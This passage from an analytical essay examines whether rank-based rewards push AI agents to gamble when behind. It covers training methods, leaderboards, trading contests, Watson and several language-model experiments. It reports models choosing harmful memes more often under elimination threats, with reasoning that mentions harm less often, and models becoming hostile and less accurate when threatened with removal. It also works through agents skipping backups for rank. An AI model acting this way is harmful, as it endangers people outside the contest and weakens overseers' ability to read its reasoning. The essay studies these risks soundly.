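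All eight attempts come from the same model, so none starts ahead. There is also no interim ranking, because the judge compares only finished attempts. But an agent might still infer that it is behind. If its search tool keeps failing halfway through a research report, the other attempts have probably had better luck, and a bold guess might then get a higher average reward than a careful but thin report. Training could in principle teach agents to guess in such cases.

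The linear reward also doesn't deter gambles that usually help but occasionally do great harm. Suppose a shortcut lets an average attempt beat five of its seven rivals 97% of the time and ruins the work the other 3%. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.69, no matter how much damage the ruined work does.

GRPO also rewards an attempt for doing better than the others in its group, because it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Unlike a rank reward, the result depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But one terrible score also raises the standard deviation, so in a group of eight, no attempt can end up more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average. ArenaRL rescales its ranks in the same way, which always gives last place in a group of eight −1.53. Training on scores can therefore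 penalize a disastrous attempt more heavily than training on ranks, but not in proportion to the damage.

ArenaFlow also changes the reward for individual steps. When an attempt wins a comparison, the judge marks the steps that contributed most. If the attempt finishes above average, those steps get extra credit, up to double the attempt's own. A below-average attempt gets no matching extra penalty, so the payoff for the marked steps is convex.

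With eight attempts, ArenaFlow can give the winner's most important step +3.06, while a step in the last-placed attempt receives −1.53. An attempt that always finishes either first or last, with equal probability, averages +0.76, compared with +0.44 for one that is equally likely to finish in any place. ArenaFlow therefore rewards variable results somewhat, even when the attempts are level. The agents' success at planning trips and writing reports doesn't show whether this makes them noticeably bolder.

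### Training on search rankings

An agent that revises its work between rounds is much closer to L. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to compete for a high place in search results. All the agents start with the same short document about a query. After each round they see how a search engine ranked the documents, but not the scores, and each can rewrite its own before the next round.

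For each query, or each round of a simulated contest, Mordo and colleagues paired the top-ranked document with the bottom-ranked one and ignored those in between. They trained the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely, so the bottom of the ranking matters as much as the top. A bold style of rewriting that is no better or worse on average should produce the top-ranked document about as often as the bottom-ranked one, so training should neither encourage nor discourage it.

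These agents' prompts include their standing, however. One version of the prompt contains the whole ranked list from the last two rounds, and another contains a pair of documents with their ranks from the last three rounds. An agent trained on data from simulated contests could learn to make one kind of edit when it is first and another when it is last. It can also choose its risk, to some extent, by changing a few words or rewriting the whole document.

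Outside training, the reward may be more concentrated in the top ranks. Website owners want a high rank because it brings visitors and revenue, and people rarely look far down a list of results. An agent trained with rewards spread fairly evenly across ranks may later work for a publisher who gains little from any place below the first few, so its incentives do not depend on the training method alone.

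### Keeping only the best variant

Developers also reward rank when they make many versions of an agent, test them all and keep the best. This can favor riskier versions even if the versions have no information about the competition and cannot adjust their risk, as long as some are riskier than others.

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants once each. Fifty are cautious and score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The other fifty are risky and score 48 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The best of fifty draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the expected best scores are

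cautious: 50 + 2.25 × 2 = 54.5

risky: 48 + 2.25 × 8 = 66.

A developer who keeps only the top scorer will almost certainly keep a risky variant, since a cautious one would win less than once in 10,000 such tests. The winner's high score was mostly luck. If the developer tests it again, it will score 48 on average, two points below the average of each cautious variant it beat.

How many variants survive makes a large difference:

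| Variants kept out of 100 | Share of them that are risky |
|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | About 97% |
| 37 | About 50% |
| 50 | About 42% |

The risky variants gain from selection only if the developer keeps fewer than about 37 variants. Because the risky variants also have a lower average, this limit is below the 50 that Gaba and colleagues' rule would give.

If the developer copies the survivors, alters them slightly and tests them again, a tendency to take risks can spread through the population by selection, without anyone choosing it. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) models this process and examines when contests with only one winner lead to the survival of risk-takers. In the example above, risk-takers survive because they produce more of the very highest scores. A variant with equally variable scores, but whose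 risks offered a small possible gain and a large possible loss, would rarely come first.

More testing weakens the effect. Suppose the developer averages each variant's scores over 25 tasks, and luck on one task is independent of luck on another. The standard deviations fall to 0.4 and 1.6, and the expected best scores are 50.9 for the cautious group and 51.6 for the risky one. With 100 tasks, the expected best scores are 50.4 and 49.8, so the cautious group is ahead. But averaging doesn't help if every task shares the same risk, as would happen with trading agents that all depend on the same market rising. It also doesn't reveal a loss so rare that it never occurs in testing.

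ArenaFlow contains a mild form of this kind of selection. It stores useful strategies that the agent can use in later tasks, and it adds new ones only from comparisons that involved the tournament's winner, so a strategy that won through luck can be stored too. ArenaFlow then tracks how much each strategy contributes to later wins and, after a minimum number of trials, drops those with a poor record, which should remove many of the lucky ones.

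This kind of selection produces agents that take more risk whether they are ahead or behind, whereas L gambled because W was in front. A risky agent produced this way is therefore not evidence that AI agents respond to falling behind, though it could be just as dangerous.

### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards are the most visible rankings of AI models, but it is mainly the developers who compete on them. On the Arena leaderboards, formerly known as LMArena, people compare the answers of two models and vote for the one they prefer. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the version for web applications, where scores come from the Bradley–Terry model. In its usual form, this says that a model with score a beats a model with score b with probability

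1/(1 + e^−(a − b)).

A model's score therefore reflects how often it wins and whom it beats. As with ArenaRL's reward, a model that is level with its rivals gains nothing from making its answers more variable, because it still wins half the time, though a weaker model might gain. Rewards are concentrated at the top because journalists and customers give far more attention to the model in first place than to the one in tenth, not because of the scoring formula.

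The developer can see its position and act on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Publishing only the best variant's score would raise the published score even if all the variants were identical. If random error in a measured score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points above its true level. A developer that submits varied models can expect to do better still, so it has a reason to try unusual ones.

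Meta also tailored a model to the contest. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. In response, LMArena changed its policies and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Meta's customisation looks like an ordinary response to rank, because it improved the model's chance of winning votes and did not obviously involve a gamble.

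The model usually has no rank to react to, because it finishes its answer before anyone votes. According to Epoch AI, every model on the web-application leaderboard gets a prompt that begins by casting it as an expert engineer and promising a $1 million tip for a good job. The tip is imaginary, but as described it would depend only on the model's own work, not on how other models did. A model may recognise that it is being tested, but it would still not know whether it was ahead.

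Leaderboards can change a model's behaviour indirectly. If a developer trains on the votes, the training rewards the model for winning comparisons. If the developer makes many variants and releases the one with the highest score, the lower scores of the others don't count. Both can happen even if the model has no information about the leaderboard.

### Live contests

Games and markets let agents act repeatedly, so they can fall behind with time left to respond. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes contests between AI models, including poker, which Google added to test risk management. A poker player chooses how much risk to take with every bet, and the scoring determines whether it has a reason to gamble when behind. A model scored on its average winnings over thousands of hands should make the most profitable bets. In a knockout with one prize, a player who is short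 of chips late in the game may do better with bets that lose on average. The incentive to gamble also depends on the scoring in forecasting contests.

The best-known trading contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. For its first season, in October and November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade contracts on the prices of cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final standings:

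| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The public watched Nof1's trading contest as a tournament, but the six models were not really competing for rank. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model's stated goal is to maximise its profit. The sample prompts include market data and the model's own returns, cash and open positions, but no information about the other five models. They also include the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, which Nof1 supplied to discourage reckless trading.

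The models took large risks anyway. In one trade that Nof1 describes in detail, Claude had an account worth about $10,300 and bought a bitcoin position worth about $67,000, so a 1% fall in the price would have cost it about 6.5% of its money. The account was up 2.6% at the time, and Claude's written reasoning was about price trends and exit plans.

Nof1's instructions are a more likely cause of this trading than an attempt to chase the lead, though the two could look the same to someone who saw only the trades and the public ranking. In early tests, the models made so many small trades that they lost their profits to fees, so Nof1 encouraged fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage, which lets a trader hold positions worth more than its account.

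From the start, the models also differed in how much risk they took. In trial runs before the season, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's, and it went on to win. This fits the argument about keeping only the best variant, because the competitor with the widest spread of possible results is more likely than the others to come first, and also to come last. But one win among six models is very weak evidence for that argument.

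Season 1.5, which began in November 2025, came much closer to L's contest. Eight models traded American shares in four separate competitions. According to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025), one competition, called Situational Awareness, let the models follow their rivals' results and their own ranking. The other three were an ordinary competition, one that stressed protecting capital, and one that required high leverage in every trade.

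Lu's student project *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, which draws on Nof1's website, describes the goal of Situational Awareness mode as becoming number one rather than growing the account over the long term. If that is accurate, the mode meets all four conditions: the goal depends on rank, only first place meets it, the models can see where they stand, and they can choose their risk through position size.

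Alpha Arena still differs from L's contest in an important way, because L gets a bonus for winning, while the models are instructed to win. Nof1 did not train them specifically for the task, at least in the first season. The contest can therefore show how a model responds to an instruction to finish first, but not how training it with a reward for finishing first would change its behavior.

The results are hard to interpret even as evidence about instructions. ThinkAdvisor (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says the eight models lost about a third of their money overall and finished in profit in only six of 32 cases. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in Situational Awareness, where it made only 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

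Knowing the ranking may not be why Grok traded rarely and Qwen traded often. The two models may trade at different rates anyway, since Nof1 had already found wide differences in how often models traded during the first season, when none of them was shown a ranking. The number of trades is also a poor measure of risk, because a few very large positions can be more dangerous than a thousand small ones.

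Comparing the same model across modes would be better, but each contest lasted only two weeks and each model ran only once in each. Nof1 warned after the first season's launch that small changes in wording greatly affected behaviour, and that the order of the models changed from one run to the next. The modes also have different stated goals, so a change in behaviour might come from the goal or from seeing the ranking.

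Even within Situational Awareness, comparing leading models with trailing ones would have the same problem as in mutual funds and weightlifting, because taking risks also affects rank. Nof1 could avoid this by running many copies of one model with identical accounts and market data, and telling some that they were first and others that they were last.

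## What AI agents do when they are behind

A program that maximises its chance of winning takes different risks at different scores, even if it has no rule for when it is behind and nothing like frustration or pride. A well-documented example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

Three players compete in each game. A correct answer adds the clue's value to a player's score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. The player with the highest score wins that amount and returns for the next episode. Second place pays only $1,000 more than third, so the contest is nearly winner-take-all.

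Watson tried to answer whenever its confidence in its best answer passed a threshold. It normally used a threshold of about 50%, which should maximise the expected score. Near the end of a game, it instead calculated the threshold that gave it the best chance of winning. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which one $2,000 clue remains before the final round and the opponents have $13,000 and $6,600. Watson should answer if it is at least 12% confident when it has just under $13,000, but only if it is at least 65% confident when it has just over that amount.

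When Watson is just behind, it should therefore gamble on an answer with 20% confidence, even though this loses $1,200 on average. It should refuse to gamble on an answer with 60% confidence when it is just ahead, even though this gains $400 on average. The fund managers L and W behave the same way, and this behaviour follows from the objective alone.

Leaders do not always have a reason to be cautious, though. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000, its nearest rival had $13,500, and the last clue before the final round was worth $800. A correct answer would have guaranteed Watson the win. If Watson answered wrongly, the rival would still have needed to answer the clue correctly to have any chance, just as if Watson had not answered. Watson's best strategy was therefore to try to answer however low its confidence, which meant a confidence threshold of zero.

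Some clues, called Daily Doubles, let one player bet up to her whole score on answering correctly. If p is the chance of a correct answer and V is the chance of winning from a given score, a bet gives Watson a winning chance of

p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet).

Watson used simulated Jeopardy! games to estimate its chance of winning. Tesauro and colleagues used the same approach to find the best bets for human contestants on the last Daily Double of more than 2,200 past games. The recommended bet averaged $5,380 for leaders and $6,970 for players who were behind.

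Contestants get these clues right more often than not, so a bigger bet usually raises their expected score. The two recommendations therefore differ because leaders should turn down more of these favorable bets, not because trailing players accept bets that lower their expected score.

People bet far less, $2,590 when leading and $3,120 when trailing. Their caution lowered leaders' chance of winning by between 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points, and trailing players' chance by between 4.8 and 5.5. Like hockey coaches, contestants who were behind took too little risk.

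The formula produced alarmingly large bets, so Watson's designers added a penalty for variable results and a limit on how much a wrong answer could hurt. These changes cut the average risk of a bet by nearly a third and lowered Watson's chance of winning a game by only 0.3 percentage points. For the televised match, they also gave Watson half credit for second place, which discouraged bets that might drop it to third.

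AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. In 2016 it lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol, and after falling behind in that game it made several moves that looked like blunders. A program with this objective gains nothing by losing narrowly, so when sound play would lose, it may choose a move that works only if the opponent overlooks the reply. But AlphaGo had also misjudged the position, so not every strange move was a sensible gamble.

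A language model in a contest has to infer from its instructions what counts as success, whether it is ahead or behind, and whether a gamble would help, because it was not built to maximize its chance of winning that particular contest. It may get any of these wrong.

### Language models in a race

One test uses the race from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players choose between Safe and Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* extends it from two players to as many as five. In the larger races, copies of the same model competed with each other. For two small OpenAI models, the researchers compared the choices that copies made in different positions in the race.

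GPT-5-nano chose the Unsafe option 19.7% of the time when it was leading and 33.1% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.6% of the time when leading and 86.5% when last, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In other races, the prompt gave each company's executive a personality on a six-level scale from cautious to risk-seeking. The table groups the levels in pairs and shows how often GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe.

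| Personality in the prompt | Leading or tied for the lead | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Intermediate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

These descriptions had a much larger effect than position. Across seven models, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. A developer who writes "bold" in the instructions may therefore change an agent's behaviour far more than a rival's lead would.

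In the bottom two rows, leaders chose Unsafe more often than agents in last place. As with the human players, those who often choose Unsafe tend to get in front, so this difference does not mean that being ahead made the leaders reckless.

Suppose a cautious agent chooses Unsafe 30% of the time and a bold one 70%, and neither considers whether it is ahead or behind. After one round, the bold agent is ahead 49% of the time, the cautious one is ahead 9% of the time, and otherwise they are level. When one is ahead, the leader chooses Unsafe 64% of the time in the next round and the follower 36%.

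That bias makes leaders look riskier, so it cannot explain the first row, where agents in last place chose Unsafe more often. Other features of the comparison could explain it. The study counts agents tied for first as leaders, so every agent is a leader in the first round. GPT-5-nano usually opened with Safe in two-player races. If it did the same in larger races, those openings would lower the leaders' figure even if its later choices did not depend on its position.

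An agent also cannot be last unless a rival has already played Unsafe, so GPT-5-nano may have been reacting to its rivals' moves rather than to their lead. The rules still let an agent that expects to lose choose Unsafe at no risk. The 13-point difference is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-5-nano was trying to catch up.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict GPT-5-nano's choices in two-player races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the statistical model was no better than guessing at telling Unsafe choices from Safe ones. The gap between the players accounted for 44% of the weight in the statistical model's predictions, but since those predictions were so poor, this isn't strong evidence that position matters.

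Claude Opus 5 based its choices on the stated risk level. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. It showed no sign of trying to catch up, but it rarely fell behind, because both players in each race were copies of Claude Opus 5 and made nearly the same choices. Pairing it with a model that takes more risks would better test how it acts when behind.

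A model may also fail to detect that it is behind. The only model tested on how well it could follow the race was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model not among those above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff of a choice 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but a study of how they respond to rank should test this.

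Qwen's choices also depended on irrelevant details. One test replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and varied the story around the game. Some stories changed the rate of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but none changed it when Q meant Safe. A difference of a few points between leaders and followers means little if swapping the letters can have a larger effect.

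### The threat of elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of pressure. Ten language models played investors who chose internet memes about news events and decided which online forum to post them in. Each post earned or lost karma, a score based on simulated votes. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability, spread false claims about a public figure or called for violence.

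A harmless funny meme with a base value of b earned 6b karma in the right forum. A harmful one earned the same if it stayed up, but it had a 30% chance of removal, which cost 4b. Its expected karma was therefore

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

Harmful memes had somewhat higher base values than funny ones, averaging 850 against 757. A harmful meme that stayed up earned about 5,100 karma, compared with about 4,500 for a funny one, but removals reduced the average for harmful memes to about 2,550. Choosing a harmful meme therefore resembled buying L's speculative shares, with a higher possible gain and a lower average. The agents knew the chance of removal and that removal carried a penalty, but they did not know the memes' values.

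In the normal version, agents started with 15,000 karma and aimed for 25,000. In the high-pressure version, the target was 50,000, and the prompt described a losing streak, attributed it to cautious play and warned of elimination. The rate of harmful choices rose in all ten models, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The increases ranged from 6.9 points for Mistral Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B.

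That figure is for all the pressures combined. Sakib and colleagues separated some of them in a further test of three models, using the same events and starting positions throughout.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Tells the agent to maximise karma aggressively | −2.0 points |
| Adds threatening language only | −3.0 |
| Raises the target, without elimination | −1.0 |
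| Adds an elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 |
| Adds aggressive wording to the elimination rule | +2.0 |

Only the elimination rule had an effect clearly different from zero, and even that effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 17 points. In a separate test of the same models, a higher target and an elimination rule together raised harmful choices by 29.3 points. Adding a record of losses to the prompt did not make the agents gamble more, as the increase was then only 14.4 points.

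These agents were all behind a fixed target rather than a rival, which is more like L trying to reach a pass mark than L trying to beat W. They also didn't need to gamble, because a typical funny meme in the right forum earned more than three times the target in the sample prompt, which was 1,365 karma a round. As with the people in Eriksen and Kvaløy's *No guts, no glory*, the pressure seems to have encouraged risks that did not help them reach the goal.

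Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agents chose harmful memes more often from the start, rather than increasingly as they lost karma. The evidence from any single model is weak. In the normal version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmful choices fell by 1.9 percentage points a round, which would add up to nearly 40 points over twenty rounds, but even this decline was not statistically significant. The evidence from all ten models together is more convincing. Under pressure, harmful choices rose over time in five models and fell in the other five, and the average trend was almost exactly flat.

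The threat may have suggested to the models that the task called for boldness, rather than prompting them to protect themselves. When three of them advised a client under the same pressure instead of investing for themselves, harmful choices rose by a further 9.1 points on average.

In the normal version, GPT-5.1's written reasoning included words suggesting harm or risk before every harmful choice, but under pressure it did so before only 43% of them. This measure is crude because it relies on a list of words, but the drop suggests that an agent's explanations may become less informative when its behaviour gets worse.

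In a separate tournament, all ten models competed with each other and could see a live leaderboard. Agents chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time when they were above the median position and 37.8% when they were below it, so their standing appeared to make no difference.

But the comparison pools ten very different models. In the final standings, the top five chose harmful memes 29% of the time on average and the bottom five 63%. Models that chose more harmful memes lost more karma and fell behind, so that difference is not a response to rank. It could still hide one, and it would be better to compare each model's choices when it was above the median with its choices when it was below. The comparison's two pooled figures are also both lower than the 46% average for all ten models, so they apparently leave out some decisions.

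Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Models that often choose harmful memes also have more removals, but the final standings suggest that this explains only about five percentage points of the gap. The agents may have been chasing losses rather than responding to their rank.

### Short stacks and debates with one winner

None of these studies of language models randomly assigned agents to be behind. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a poker study, comes closer because the researchers set each player's chip count. Players normally started with 1,000 chips, but in one test a single model had only 500 or 100 while its opponents had 1,000.

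Most models became more cautious when they had fewer chips, entering fewer hands and making fewer raises before the first shared cards appeared. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. This behavior did not look like a desperate attempt to catch up.

The models had little reason to bet recklessly when they were short of chips. The prompt asked them to choose a legal action, but set no deadline and offered no prize for finishing first. Having few chips also changes which hands are worth playing, whatever a player's rank, because a player can win no more from each opponent than she puts in. Rong and colleagues therefore show that a shortage of chips alone does not make these models reckless, but they do not show how the models would respond to a winner-take-all prize.

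The models also played differently before anyone took away their chips. When every player at the table was a copy of the same model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 became bolder and won 31% of all hands, while Gemini became more cautious and won 8%. Here too, comparing winners with losers would partly measure differences that existed from the start.

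In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four models debated a question over several rounds. In one version, the prompt said that only one model could win and that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. The study did not examine whether models behaved differently when they were ahead or behind.

The models then boasted more, used more inflammatory language and attacked each other more often. When they wrote persuasive essays, their score for this behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and their score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On search questions with a definite answer, accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

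A neutral judge who commented on each round reduced the hostile behaviour. In the essay debates, factual accuracy recovered to 0.36, but on the search questions accuracy fell further, to 0.10.

Ma and colleagues show that a contest can make language models behave worse, but boasting is not the same as taking a risk. An agent may boast at any point in the contest because it expects this to improve its chances. The prompt also combined a single prize with a threat of removal, so the separate effect of each is unknown. If Sakib and colleagues' results apply here, the threat may have mattered more.

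### The missing experiment

None of these studies fully tests whether agents gamble because they are behind. A researcher would have to assign each agent's standing at random, keep the task the same, and vary the prize and the time left.

A simple test could give an agent 50 points and a single rival that has already finished. In each round, the agent would choose between a safe option that adds 5 points and a risky one that has a 30% chance of adding 15 and a 70% chance of losing 15. The risky option loses 6 points on average.

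| Rival's score | Rounds left | Reward | Better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | Prize for the higher score | Risky |
| 60 | 3 | Prize for the higher score | Safe |
| 40 | 1 | Prize for the higher score | Safe |
| 60 | 1 | Payment for each point | Safe |

In the first case, the agent is certain to lose with 55 points if it takes the safe option, but has a 30% chance of winning if it takes the risky one. With three rounds left, it can reach 65 points and be certain to win by taking the safe option every time. If the rival has only 40 points, the agent is ahead and a gamble could only make it lose the prize. If the agent earns a fixed amount for each point, the rival's score does not matter.

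If an agent chose the risky option only in the first case, it would be responding to the incentive that rank creates. If it also chose that option with three rounds left, it would be gambling whenever it was behind, whether or not it needed to. If it chose the risky option even when paid by the point, it might care about rank for its own sake, like the participants in Dijk and colleagues' experiment. If it gambled in every case, it would have a general preference for risk.

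The agent's own score is 50 in every case, so it never has a bigger loss to recover in one case than in another. The researcher would write the starting situation for each decision, so earlier risk-taking could not determine who was ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* already uses a related method, in which a model makes a new choice at a saved point in a race and the choice does not affect what happens next.

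Researchers should also ask the agent who is ahead and how likely each option is to win, preferably in a separate run so that the questions do not influence its choice. They should repeat the test with different stories and labels, because these affected Qwen so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risky choices from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 independent decisions in each group. Repeating one prompt 1,100 times would not be enough, because a model may give much the same answer every time.

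A further version could add a threat of removal, separate from the prize, because Sakib and colleagues found that elimination affected behaviour more than a higher target did. Another could compare copies of a model trained with rank rewards to copies trained with absolute rewards, because none of the language-model studies above tests what a model would learn from training on rank.

In this test, the agent risks only points. To find out whether an agent would endanger others for rank, researchers could replace the risky option with one that nearly always adds 15 points but occasionally does serious simulated harm to someone outside the contest. An agent that took this option when it was behind, but refused it when it was ahead or rewarded for each point, would be endangering others for rank, which is the behaviour that makes rank rewards worrying.

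## When a gamble for rank could cause a catastrophe

A hockey team that pulls its goalie and concedes another goal loses one game, which it would probably have lost anyway. A gamble endangers other people only if it can cause serious harm outside the contest. Rewarding competitors by rank does not discourage such gambles, because the competitor in last place gets the same reward whether it loses by one point or by a million.

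Suppose two AI agents compete to move a company's customer records to a new system, and the higher score wins. The safe plan makes a backup first and scores 10. The risky plan skips the backup. It scores 11 with probability 99%, but with probability 1% it destroys the records and scores −1,000,000. Its average score is

0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,989.

Yet the risky plan beats the safe one 99% of the time, so an agent rewarded for its rank would nearly always choose it, even though an agent rewarded for its score never would.

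This gamble also appeals to an agent that isn't behind. If the two agents start level, the risky plan raises each one's chance of winning from 50% to 99% against a safe rival, and from 1% to 50% against a risky one. Both therefore skip the backup, and each has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had made one. But the chance that at least one of them destroys the records is now 2%, and with ten agents all taking the risky plan, it is almost 10%.

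An agent with a small lead is more dangerous than its rival. Suppose one agent starts half a point ahead. If it plays safe, its rival can overtake it 99% of the time by skipping the backup, so the leader has to skip the backup too. The trailing agent then does best to play safe and hope the leader has an accident. If both choose at the same time and each uses its best mix of plans, the leader skips the backup more than 99.9% of the time and the trailing agent only about 1%.

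A leader that is two points ahead can guarantee a win by playing safe. If it does, the trailing agent loses with either plan, so it has no rank-based reason to prefer the plan that leaves the records intact.

### The argument by premise

For rank reward to lead an agent that is behind into a catastrophe, five things have to be true of it at once:

1. Its reward depends on finishing order.
2. It knows that it is behind.
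3. It has a risky option that improves its chance of winning.
4. If the gamble fails, people outside the contest suffer severe harm.
5. Nothing else deters it.

Few real rewards depend only on rank, and a steady payment for each point would discourage this gamble, as it discouraged L's gamble. Against a tied rival that plays safe, the risky plan raises a competitor's chance of winning the prize by 49 percentage points but lowers its average score by 9,999 points. The gamble is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 20,000 points.

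That reply assumes the agent really loses the million points, but rewards often have a floor. Manifold's *Trading tournament payouts*, a planning note from a prediction-market company, points out that traders in a contest make riskier bets than they otherwise would because they can lose money trading but their payouts can't fall below zero. An agent whose reward was its score, but never less than zero, would average 10.89 from the risky plan and 10 from the safe one, so it would skip the backup even if it had no rival.

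The second premise can fail if an agent doesn't know its standing or is wrong about it. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) models a contest in which each player mistakenly thinks he is the favourite. Such players can take less risk than rational ones, because a favourite wants luck to matter less. An overconfident agent that was behind might therefore play safe. This objection is good when the only gambles are long shots, which mainly tempt competitors who are behind, but weak in the records example, where agents that are level or narrowly ahead also gamble.

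As for the third premise, a wider spread of scores need not include any chance of disaster. The risky plan's scores have a standard deviation of about 99,500, but so do those of its mirror image, a plan that destroys nothing and scores 9 with probability 99% and 1,000,020 with probability 1%. So an agent whose results become more variable when it falls behind has not necessarily become more dangerous. The premise holds only if the agent has access to something valuable and a shortcut that usually works.

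One objection to the fourth premise is that a capable agent may see that an accident would end the contest for it too, because the company would shut it down and cancel the prize. How much this deters the agent depends on how bad it considers an accident compared with losing. Suppose it values winning at 0, an accident at −1 and losing at −*e*. If it is otherwise certain to lose, and the risky plan has a 1% chance of causing an accident and otherwise wins, the plan is worth −0.01 on average. The agent should gamble whenever *e* is more than 0.01, so it holds back only if it considers an accident at least a hundred times as bad as losing.

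Foresight is therefore not enough to prevent such a gamble. If the loser of the contest faces removal anyway, being removed for causing an accident leaves it no worse off. The objection is much stronger for a competitor with a secure lead, which has a prize to lose.

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because something else nearly always deters the agent. Developers train agents to avoid harm, restrict what they can access and require a person to approve dangerous steps. A backup that the agent cannot skip removes the problem whatever the reward. Training is less dependable, and all ten language models in the meme-posting experiment chose harmful posts more often when threatened with elimination. Agents also learn very little from rare accidents. If an agent tries the risky plan 50 times in training, it has a 61% chance of never seeing a failure, and a reward for rank would have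 strengthened the habit nearly every time.

### Laggards in technology races

Similar questions arise in models of races between developers, where the harm is more obviously catastrophic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

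When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety. If two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. A team with capability 1 chooses 0.5, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.5 and 0.2, so the stronger team wins. Because the weaker team always loses, the extra risk it accepts never leads to a disaster.

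If every team's capability is public, the second team affects the risk by putting pressure on the leader to cut safety. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. The leader can be sure of winning only if its own safety is no higher than 0.3, because the second team would then have to give up safety altogether to win. At a safety level of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and that chance rises as the lead narrows.

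Their formulas give the overall chance of disaster for these two hostile teams when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public information can be safer than private information if the teams are less hostile and capability matters little. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

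The laggard is a more direct threat in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared danger falls if it draws level. Weightlifters similarly took the most risk when they were within reach of a medal.

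*Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that making a gamble safer can make disaster more likely. Suppose a competitor who is behind refuses to deploy a technology with a 3% chance of disaster but would deploy it at 1%. Research that cuts the risk from 3% to 1% then raises the actual chance of disaster from zero to 1%.

Neither model is evidence of how anyone actually behaves, and AI agents differ from the developers in them. A disaster hurts every developer in both models, including the one that causes it, while an agent may have nothing at stake except its reward. Developers and states can also bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An agent in a contest may have nothing to trade and no way to talk to its rival. However, people choose the agents' reward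 and can change it, which no one can easily do for two rival states.

### Changing the rules

The records example is a quick way to compare contest designs. The table shows what an agent can expect from each plan if it starts level with its rivals and they all play safe.

| Design | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
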